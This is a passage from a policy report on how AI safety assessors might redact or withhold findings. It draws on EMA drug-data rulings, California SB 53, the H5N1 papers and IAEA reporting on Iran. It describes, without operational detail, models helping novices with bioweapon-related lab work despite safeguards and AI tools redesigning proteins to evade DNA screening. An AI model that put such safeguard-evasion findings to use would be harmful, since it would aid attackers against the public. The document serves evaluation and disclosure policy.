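The judges disagreed with him. *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) explains that an agency may rely on a general presumption for some categories of document, but doesn't have to. It can always examine a document passage by passage, as EMA had done. A company that objects has to identify the passages and explain how disclosing them would specifically harm it. A general claim that someone might misuse the data isn't enough.

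PTC had also not given EMA these explanations before the agency made its decision. The Court held that only the information available to EMA on that date counted, so witness statements that PTC produced later couldn't help its case. In a parallel case, the Court dismissed a similar appeal over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

EMA took the ruling to require transparency by default, with narrow exceptions. However, the Court still allowed agencies to presume that documents are confidential. The ruling strongly protects an agency that wants to publish, but may be less useful for challenging one that doesn't.

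An AI assessor can write the same rule into its agreements with developers. A developer that objects to publication would have to mark the passages and explain the harm by a fixed date, and the assessor could ignore anything that arrived later. Without this rule, a developer could object to the whole report on the day before publication.

### Developers that redact their own reports

AI laws have so far mostly left redaction to the developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for each new frontier model. The developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

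The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full text for five years. EMA labels each redaction but doesn't publish the justification, so its readers learn less in this respect.

Under SB 53, nobody has to approve a developer's redactions before the document is published. The law firm ZwillGen warns developers against excessive redaction and notes that their legal teams will have to assess what to cut. Those lawyers work for the same company as anyone who wants to hide a bad result. SB 53 also doesn't define "trade secret", so a dispute would probably depend on California's general definition.

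The state's attorney general can act afterwards. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The attorney general could argue that a redaction wasn't "necessary", or that it made the document misleading, since the law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer published nine good test results and blacked out a tenth in which its safeguards failed, a court might well find the document misleading. But the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem, and until the developer handed over the full text, would have only the developer's description of the redaction as evidence.

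Developers may rarely need to redact anything, because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments and results from large developers. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer can leave a fact out of a summary without blacking it out, or describing or justifying the omission. The redaction rule therefore protects readers mainly when a developer starts from a full document.

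The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways. Signatories publish summarised versions of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

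The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, receives their full reports, except for anything that national security law requires the developers to withhold. It can compare a summary with the original, which California's officials can't do without first obtaining the full text. But the code has no procedure for the Office to approve the summary. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers include demanding information and recalling a model, and are better suited to a serious breach than to a dispute over one paragraph.

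| | Policy 0070 | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses what to cut | The company proposes and EMA decides | The developer | The developer |
| What readers see in its place | A labelled box | A description and justification, where possible | Possibly nothing, because it is a summary |
| Who has the full text | EMA and the company | The developer, for five years | The AI Office and the developer |
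| Who can reject a redaction | EMA, subject to the EU courts | Nobody in advance; a court if the attorney general sues | Nobody in advance; the AI Office can press for changes |

Either AI regime could add a check with few new procedures. California could let an official demand the full text of a sample of redacted documents each year, and the AI Office could publish how often it found that a summary had left out something important. EMA's first year suggests that such checks would find many problems, since half of the claims it rejected were for information that was already public.

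An independent assessor that writes its own report can keep the final decision on redactions, as EMA does, if its agreements with developers provide for it. But its position is much weaker than EMA's, because a developer that dislikes its decisions can stop sharing evidence. A drug company that wants EMA to assess a new medicine has to submit its trial data even if it disagrees with the agency's decisions. The assessor and the developer could agree in advance on an outside referee, who would see the full text and rule on disputed passages while the assessor published the rest.

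## Findings that are dangerous to publish

A referee can settle a dispute over a trade secret because the developer and its competitors have the most at stake. If the disputed passage could help someone build a weapon, the people most at risk have no part in the dispute, and the developer can't accept that risk on their behalf.

The developer's wishes are a poor guide to what is safe to publish. If publishing a detailed finding has a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $100 billion of damage, the expected cost is $10 million, but the developer would bear hardly any of it. The developer may even want to publish, because the finding shows how capable its model is.

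Pooling and anonymity don't make a dangerous finding safe to publish, because they only hide whose model produced it. Readers could still use a working method printed in a report even if the assessor had averaged every score and removed every name.

### Recipes, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition is broad enough to cover trade secrets, which he lists among the risks that arise from competition. Three of his other categories are more useful here:

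- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person can work out the details. Merely knowing that something is possible can be enough to make others try it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out a promising possibility, even one that anyone could already have read about.

Redaction works best against data hazards, since the assessor can cut the dangerous steps and keep the rest. When the idea itself is dangerous, it may fit into one sentence, so the assessor may have to leave out the whole finding.

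Attention hazards are a particular problem for risk assessments, which are meant to identify the most serious dangers. An attacker has many approaches to choose from and doesn't know which would work, so a ranked list of society's worst weaknesses would save much of the search. Hiding information can also attract attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the government tried to ban it. Similarly, if a report's only redaction is in its chapter on biology, attackers know to look at biology.

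Almost any information could help someone do harm, so an assessor needs a narrower test. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, propose one for the research organisation RAND. They single out information that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a grid converts the scores into one of four risk levels. Researchers on a high-risk project may have to withhold methods or data or, in rare cases, stop the work.

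The grid makes decisions more consistent, but the scores are still largely guesses, because nobody has good records of how often published findings lead to attacks. At a US National Academies workshop, the biosecurity specialist James Diggans called for more formal norms on which information hazards count as significant.

### How much detail a policymaker needs

Suppose the assessor finds that Developer B's newest model helps untrained people with laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. The assessor could publish any of the following, listed from least to most detailed.

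| What the assessor publishes | What a policymaker gains | What an attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "AI models have become more helpful with dangerous biology." | A reason to look into it, but no idea how urgent it is | Very little |
| "Novices completed 45% of a laboratory test with the best model, and 15% with a search engine." | The size of the effect, to compare with last year's | Some encouragement to use AI |
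| "Most of the gain came from help with experiments that had gone wrong." | An idea of which safeguards to strengthen | A hint about what to ask |
| "B's model gave this help despite its safeguards." | A company to question | A model to use |
| The exact task, the requests and the model's best answers | Almost nothing more | Instructions |

The assessor can usually publish the first two statements, and often the third, because the policymaker learns most from the second and the attacker learns most from the last two. Whether the assessor can name B depends mainly on whether B has fixed the fault. Replacing 45% with a range might protect B's commercial interests, but it would hardly make the finding safer, because an attacker doesn't need the exact figure.

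B's engineers do need the exact task to fix the model, and independent scientists need it to check that the test was sound. If the test was too easy, for example, a rise from 15% to 45% might mean very little. The policymaker depends on the scientists' check, so the assessor has to find a way to show them the task without publishing it.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced this problem in 2011 with two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread between people. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but it rarely passed from person to person. Before these experiments,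 nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread between mammals.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, it was willing to release the idea but not the data. The board's advice was unanimous, and its members called it unprecedented in the life sciences, according to statements reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The advice wasn't binding, but the journals postponed publication.

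In March 2012 the board met again, after both researchers had presented new data and revised their papers. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
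| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's data? | Probably not, because the altered virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original virus |
| Would the data help health officials? | Possibly, by helping them to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and to prepare vaccines | Not soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread |
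| What would secrecy cost? | Other countries might cooperate less if the US seemed to be withholding useful health information | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing would probably not come soon |

The two sides differed largely over what one experiment had shown. *Science* promised that the revised paper would make clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. The board still said that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would let someone make a virus with both properties.

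The Dutch government looked into using export controls to block Fouchier's paper. CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* reports that both studies still appeared in full, in May and June 2012. By then, months of argument had brought them far more attention than most virology papers get.

### Sharing the full version with selected readers

The original plan failed partly because nobody could work out how to get the missing details to the people who needed them. Laboratories monitoring bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for, and the US government had said it was working on a secure way to tell them.

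In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including some who had been involved in the research and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of the two papers under tight security, then discussed who should qualify for access, who would decide, how to send the information securely and whether it would stay confidential. They concluded that nobody could set up a system for controlling access quickly enough, and that redaction was "not viable" for these papers.

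Some of them also pointed out that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. This objection matters for AI assessors too, since cutting a passage achieves little if a specialist can fill the gap. An assessor can test a redaction by asking a trusted specialist who hasn't seen the full text to reconstruct the missing passage.

Both the majority and the minority of the board still saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected readers. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes one that began operating in 2025. Microsoft's researchers had found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that they got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The researchers worked on the problem in confidence with suppliers and biosecurity organisations, and published in *Science* only after suppliers had widely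 adopted a fix.

The paper's sensitive data and code are available through IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Applicants must give their identity, employer and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The material is divided into several tiers by how hazardous it is, and IBBIS can declassify it when the risk subsides. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

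This system answers most of the questions that the WHO meeting left open, but the case was easier because the DNA suppliers who most needed the information already had their fix and no health emergency forced anyone to hurry. A confidentiality agreement can't undo a leak either. Still, an AI assessor could copy much of the system, and should do so before it has a dangerous finding to share, unlike in 2012, when everyone was trying to design one while two finished papers waited at the journals.

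### What AI developers and assessors hold back

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests how to report tests of models' biological capabilities. The forum is an industry body whose members are frontier developers. It sorts information into three tiers:

| Tier | Readers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
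| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and detailed results |
| Private | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private datasets |

The forum gives misuse and commercial concerns as reasons for keeping training data private. An assessor should record which reason applies to each item it withholds, because a company can waive only the commercial one.

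The forum also lets the results affect how much a developer publishes. It notes that some experts want more openness when a developer concludes that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check that claim, and the details are less likely to be harmful. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible for a single report, but readers who know the rule can learn about the results from the amount of detail. If an assessor publishes ten pages on chemistry and one paragraph on biology, readers will guess that the biology results were worse. Withholding the same kinds of detail in every subject, even where those details are harmless, would prevent this.

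Assessors commonly withhold the test questions. The AI Security Institute's trends report, for example, omits the details of its high-risk tasks. Withholding questions also keeps them out of future models' training data, but it makes the results harder to judge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found no example question in any of the three developers' reports it examined. One of them, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, gave results for a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. An example with the dangerous words removed would have helped, and both the forum and *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommend including one.

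An assessor can also publish results on a stand-in task, which requires similar skills but is harmless in itself. For example, it can test whether a model can find mistakes in experiments on viruses that nobody has used as weapons. The assessor can then publish more about the test, but readers have to trust that scores on the stand-in reflect scores on the dangerous task. Suppose a model's score on the stand-in rises from 60% to 75% in a year while its score on the dangerous task rises only from 35% to 38%, perhaps because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. The published trend would greatly exaggerate the change in risk. An assessor that runs both tests confidentially can at least state whether the two scores moved together.

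Assessors can also wait until someone has fixed the fault. The forum recommends keeping a model's specific weaknesses private until the developer has patched them or a set time has passed, such as 12 months. A deadline pushes the developer to act, as it does in software security, but the passing of a year doesn't in itself make the finding safer to publish. The fault may also be impossible to fix. Nobody can patch a fact about a biological virus, and if a model's weights are public, the developer can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

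In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws in widely used software. About 99% of them had no patch yet, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, so Anthropic could describe very few. Most readers therefore had to trust Anthropic about the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on just 198 manual reviews.

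Anthropic has since set up a public dashboard, which lists 37,966 candidate findings, 6,376 of them reviewed by outside security firms. Anthropic also publishes a "hash" of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, but changing even one letter produces a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't altered them since it published the hash.

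An AI assessor could do the same with its full report, but the hash of a short text could reveal the text. If the assessor published the hash of "Developer D, 40%", a reader could hash all 404 combinations of the four developers and the whole percentages from 0 to 100, and find the one that matched. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents this.

### Harmless releases that combine

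Several documents can be dangerous together even if each is harmless separately. Security officials call this the mosaic effect. A reader can combine the documents to work out a method or a target, much as they could combine clues to identify an unnamed developer.

Suppose an assessor reports that AI helps novices mainly with failed experiments, a developer's report mentions a subject that its filter doesn't cover yet, and an academic paper explains where beginners in that subject usually get stuck. Each author has good reason to think their own text is safe, but someone who reads all three knows which model to use and what to ask it.

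A few documents together can be enough to guide an attacker, since each may rule out most of the approaches the attacker could try. Checking every combination by hand is also hard, since 20 documents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

AI makes it much easier to combine documents. A memo published by EBRC (2026), a US engineering biology consortium, warns that models that can combine data from separate repositories create risks that the existing system for managing biological data was not designed to handle.

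An assessor can use the same ability to check its own drafts, by giving a capable model the draft and all the relevant public information and asking what someone could piece together from them. It would have to do this on a secure system, because the answer could be more dangerous than any of the documents. It should also use a version of the model that doesn't refuse such questions, or it might mistake a refusal for a sign that the draft is safe.

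Later publications could make a harmless report dangerous, so the assessor should withhold somewhat more detail than currently seems necessary, particularly on subjects where many others are publishing. Assessors that test the same models could also agree on how much detail to publish.

### What secrecy costs defenders

People who defend against attacks also need information, and there may be too many of them for an access list. In January 2020, scientists in China released the genome of the new coronavirus, and vaccine developers began work within days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how a recent proposal to restrict some biological data would have worked in those weeks.

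*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data that AI makes particularly risky, with governments regularly reassessing the restrictions. That should leave most research unaffected. But such restrictions are hard to apply to a new virus, because officials have to classify the data when they know least about the virus and others need the data most urgently.

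Limited access also favours defenders who are already well connected. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). These companies make software that billions of people use, so it was reasonable to start with them, but most other organisations had to wait for patches.

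Secrecy can also benefit the people who keep the secrets. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that officials with access to classified information gain status from it and so tend to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz thought openness would make a country stronger, even militarily. A developer may likewise be tempted to describe an embarrassing failure as too dangerous to discuss.

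Whether secrecy helps depends largely on who can act on the information. If one company can fix a fault, the assessor can tell that company first and publish later. A few dozen DNA suppliers can also keep a secret while they update their screening. Monitoring a disease may take hundreds of laboratories in many countries, and a secret shared that widely probably won't last. Publishing may then be the better choice despite the risk, as the majority of the US board concluded in 2012.

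An assessor can sometimes tell defenders what to do without telling them why. For example, it could advise all DNA suppliers to install the latest version of their screening software. This still carries some risk. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw the update fixed, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn such flaws into working attacks. Defenders who don't know the reason for an update may also put off installing it, so the assessor should at least tell them how urgent it is.

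## Nuclear safeguards: standard public conclusions above a restricted report

Nuclear inspectors also hold evidence that is commercially sensitive and dangerous to release. The layout of a uranium enrichment plant could help a competitor, a thief or a government that wants a bomb, yet other countries need to know whether the plant's owner is building a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, names each country and publishes a standard conclusion about it, but keeps most of its measurements confidential. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's trends report gave scores without names.

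In the nuclear field, "safeguards" means the reporting and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

### What the agency collects

Most countries have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. They must tell the agency how much they have, where it is and how their facilities are designed, and let inspectors check. A country can also adopt an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places so they can also look for undeclared material.

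In 2025, Japan's 2,177 users of nuclear material and related items sent their regulator 4,958 accounting reports, and the government forwarded the required ones to the IAEA, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Results of Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* (2026). The agency also gathers its own evidence. That year it made nearly 3,000 checks in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

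The standard agreement dates from the early 1970s and requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may publish summary figures on a country's nuclear material only if the country and the agency's Board of Governors both agree. Some countries publish their own figures. Japan, for example, reported that it had 212,923 kg of plutonium at the end of 2025, 81% of it at commercial power reactors.

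### Who reads what

The agency reports in three layers.

| Document | Readers | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards Statement | The public, once a year | Standard conclusions for named countries |
| Safeguards Implementation Report | Member governments, once a year | The same conclusions, with a fuller account of the year's inspections and problems |
| Country reports | The Board and other member governments, several times a year for Iran | Detailed findings on one country, often with exact figures |

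The Statement opens the Safeguards Implementation Report. Each year the agency's staff send the whole report to the Board of 35 governments and ask it to release only the Statement and a background section, as they did in the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016). Shimizu, speaking for Japan in June 2026, supported the "partial release" of the report for 2025.

The public therefore reads the same conclusions as the governments. This makes it much harder for an assessor to soften what it tells the public unnoticed than if it wrote a separate public summary.

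### The standard conclusions

The agency reaches its conclusion about a country with a comprehensive agreement in three steps:

1. It asks whether it has the legal rights it needs. Some countries with little or no nuclear material still have the original version of a "small quantities protocol", a text from 1974 that suspends many of their duties, including the duty to give the agency a first full list of their material. The agency draws no conclusion for them.
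2. It looks for signs that the country has diverted declared material, or has secretly produced or processed material at a declared facility. If it can check and finds none, it concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.
3. If the country has an additional protocol, the agency also looks for undeclared material and activities in the country as a whole. Once it has finished this evaluation and found no sign of any, it concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Inspectors call this the broader conclusion.

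The Statement for 2025, published in June 2026, covers 190 countries. The Japanese regulator summarises it as follows.

| Agreement in force | Countries | Conclusion for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive, with additional protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with additional protocol | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of undeclared material continues |
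| Comprehensive only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive only | 1 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities at facilities that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect; no conclusion for some of the others |
| Comprehensive only | 11 | None |
| Voluntary offer (the five recognised nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Safeguarded material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the country withdrew it as the agreement allows |
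| Specific items only (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered remained in peaceful activities |

The agency also drew no conclusion for three members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with no agreement in force. The table leaves out North Korea, where inspectors don't work, and Taiwan, which the agency treats separately.

A country could run a secret enrichment plant and still get the narrower conclusion, which covers only "declared" material, as long as inspectors found nothing wrong with the material it had reported. The broader conclusion, which covers "all" material, is a much stronger claim, but it depends on how hard the agency has looked, because "no indication" of undeclared material means that inspectors found no sign of any and doesn't prove that none exists.

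### What the fixed wording hides

These conclusions are very coarse threshold verdicts. Of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements, 170 get one of two favourable conclusions. Readers can't tell from them how much nuclear material a country has or how close inspectors came to a different conclusion.

Countries can also be in the same group for different reasons. Ukraine has both agreements but not the broader conclusion, because inspectors can't verify some of the material it declared before Russia's invasion. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the obstacles are outside Ukraine's control and the agency found nothing that raised a proliferation concern. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, whose additional protocol took effect only in 2025, is presumably in the same group because its evaluation has barely begun.

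The 11 countries with no conclusion are not under suspicion either. The IAEA stopped drawing conclusions for countries with the original small quantities protocol because that protocol gave it too few rights to support one. There were 15 such countries in 2024, and the missing conclusion may have encouraged some of them to change their protocols, though the agency and other governments had also been pressing them to for years.

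The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries in both 2024 and 2025. Because it names the countries, anyone can compare the lists to see whether they were the same 75. The totals alone wouldn't show this, and the averages of AI developers had the same problem.

### When the wording changes

The agency uses the same sentences every year, so readers notice when one is missing. In a letter of 29 January 2026, it warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. The Statement for 2025 then gave Iran the split conclusion in the table and called the agency's inability to verify some of the material, including highly enriched uranium, a proliferation concern.

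That addition matters because inspectors also couldn't verify some of Ukraine's declared material, but Ukraine still got the usual conclusion about its declared material, with no warning. Iran, by contrast, had refused access and had uranium close to weapons grade. Readers can tell from two short phrases that the agency regards the cases very differently, without seeing any measurements.

An AI assessor could use wording of this kind. Suppose that in year 2 of the invented example it names all the developers and applies the 25% line for safeguard failures. A lets it test any model, including internal ones, while B, C and E submit only models they have chosen. The assessor could then publish the following:

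| Developer | Published conclusion, year 2 |
| --- | --- |
| A | No indication that any model was above the line |
| B and E | No indication that any submitted model was above the line |
| C | A submitted model was above the line |
| D | No conclusion, because the developer has withdrawn |

D can no longer leave without readers noticing. If A's conclusion changed to "any submitted model" in year 3, readers would know that A had stopped giving full access, even if its failure rate was still confidential. But B's rise from 20% to 24% would remain hidden, as it was with bands.

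Fixed wording also encourages readers to find meaning in every edit, even stylistic ones. An assessor should therefore publish definitions of its standard phrases and explain any departure from them. Governments have never agreed on definitions of "diversion" and "non-compliance", so the nuclear system is an imperfect model here.

### The 2011 annex on Iran

In November 2011 the agency attached an annex on "possible military dimensions" to its regular report on Iran. The annex described work on detonators, computer models of nuclear explosions and the design of a missile warhead. The agency concluded that Iran had carried out activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device, that these had been part of an organised programme until the end of 2003, and that some might still be going on.

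The main report repeated the standard wording with little change. It said the agency was still verifying that Iran had not diverted declared material, and that it couldn't give credible assurance about undeclared material. Anyone who read only those sentences would have missed the most important new information about Iran in years.

The annex rested partly on more than a thousand pages of documents and on information from more than ten unnamed countries. The agency considered the information credible overall because material from different sources agreed on technical details, people and dates. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it hadn't received copies of many of them, which the agency could share only with its sources' permission. An AI assessor would be in the same position if a former employee gave it evidence about D on condition that D never saw it. D might have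 a good answer, but it couldn't give one without knowing what the evidence was.

The agency gave the Board its final assessment in December 2015. It found that Iran had made a coordinated effort at weapons work before the end of 2003, that this effort had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and that there were no credible indications of such work after 2009.

Questions about undeclared material later came up again, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025) linked three sites to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* called the evidence compelling but "not revelatory", because it mostly added detail to what people already knew. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

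The annual conclusion on Iran for 2024 was nevertheless favourable. All 15 countries without a conclusion that year had the original small quantities protocol, which Iran doesn't have, so Iran must have been among the countries whose declared material was found to have remained in peaceful activities. The two findings are compatible because the Board's finding was about *undeclared* material. But the annual Statement alone would have given readers little warning of the Board's decision.

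### Restricted reports in the newspapers

Reports on Iran are marked "For official use only", but journalists usually have them within hours. The Associated Press quoted one in November 2025 on the day the agency issued it (Liechtenstein, 2025, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*), and did the same in February 2026 in a story carried by PBS. Reuters (2026) saw the June reports before the Board met to discuss them. The Associated Press and Reuters both quoted another report on 13 November 2026, the day it came out.

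The Board itself usually releases these reports soon afterwards. It released the IAEA's report of November 2025 after eight days and the February 2026 report after five. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), issued on 4 June, became public after six days. The restriction therefore works more like a short press embargo, giving governments a few days to read a report before they debate it.

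With so many readers, leaks are hardly surprising. Suppose each government that receives a report has only a 2% chance of passing it to a journalist, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the Board's 35 members does so is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

If each government that received a restricted report had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among the IAEA's roughly 180 member states would be about 97%. For an AI assessor that sent a restricted annex to 30 governments, it would be about 45%. Some governments also have a strong interest in publicizing a report on a rival, so 2% seems too low in those cases.

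The fuller annual report can also leak. A law blog posted the whole Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015, although the agency had asked the Board to release only part of it.

An agency that expects leaks has good reason to leave its most sensitive information out of its restricted reports. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group that has long studied Iran's programme, complained that the June 2026 report gave much less detail on where Iran's enriched uranium was than Director General Rafael Grossi had given in interviews. Grossi may have been freer to share an informed guess with a journalist than in a formal report. Still, governments that relied on the restricted report would have learned less about the uranium's location than people who followed the news.

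### Iran after the attacks

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month.

The agency could still estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that more highly enriched material. The June 2026 report gives these figures with their date, then states that the agency can't provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. Without that statement, the many readers who want a current figure could easily have mistaken the old one for it.

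Inspectors later returned to the facilities that the attacks had not affected, visiting each at least once by February 2026, according to the Associated Press. These visits allowed the agency to draw a conclusion about declared material there for 2025. Inspectors did not get into the damaged enrichment plants, although the agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped all verification there. By early June its inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The public Statement for 2025, published that month, was therefore out of date. Its favourable conclusion covered material at facilities that inspectors could no longer visit, and a reader could easily have thought it described the present. An AI assessor should put the date of its last test beside every verdict, since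 a developer can replace a model in less time than the agency takes to publish its annual conclusions.

The agency can still use satellite images. These showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but they couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The June report doesn't establish whether Iran diverted the uranium.

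The standard language started to become less informative. In both February and June, the agency wrote that its loss of knowledge about the material needed attention "with the utmost urgency". Reuters found very little change between the two sets of reports, although in the meantime a war had begun and inspectors had lost access to most of the remaining facilities. An assessor that uses its strongest phrase early has no stronger one to use when things get worse, just as C's failure rate could keep rising without changing its place in the top band.

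In November the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Its June report had not used those words about the plant. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025 but had never let inspectors see it. The agency still didn't know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. Iran replied that talks on inspections couldn't resume while the US president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press report in Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

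### What an AI assessor lacks

The agency can publish so little and remain credible largely because it has legal powers. A country with a comprehensive agreement must report its nuclear material and admit inspectors. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025, but the agency maintains that no country can suspend its agreement. The Board can also refer a breach to the UN Security Council. If D stops sharing results under a voluntary arrangement, it breaks no rule, and "no conclusion" may mean only that D was too busy to share them.

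The agency also knows a lot about what it is missing. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, so the agency can list those it hasn't been able to visit. An assessor that depends on submissions has no such list of a developer's internal models, and may not realise that the most capable one is missing. Even the agency can't give credible assurance about what a country hasn't declared unless that country applies the additional protocol, which Iran stopped doing in February 2021.

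Inspectors can compare a country's reports with their own samples, seals and cameras. An AI assessor can check a developer's claims this way only for released models, unless the developer gives the assessor access to its systems.

Legal powers don't guarantee access, as Iran shows. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran turned against the agency after the Board's finding and the airstrikes, accusing the Director General of bias. The airstrikes followed the finding so closely that nobody can tell how much the finding alone would have reduced Iran's cooperation, but an AI developer could stop cooperating without being provoked by a war.

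The closest nuclear parallel to voluntary AI testing is the arrangement with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). These states offer some of their facilities for safeguards, and the agency chooses from those. It concludes only that the nuclear material at the selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or that the country withdrew it under the agreement. That conclusion is true even though all five states have nuclear weapons. An assessor that tests only what developers choose to submit should similarly limit its conclusions to "the models that B submitted" rather than "B's models".

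## Chemical weapons inspection: classified evidence and redacted reports

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks whether countries comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Nuclear inspectors mainly check whether a country's material is where it should be, but OPCW inspectors also investigate particular attacks, so they have to tell the public what happened, and sometimes who was responsible, using witnesses and samples that the public can't see.

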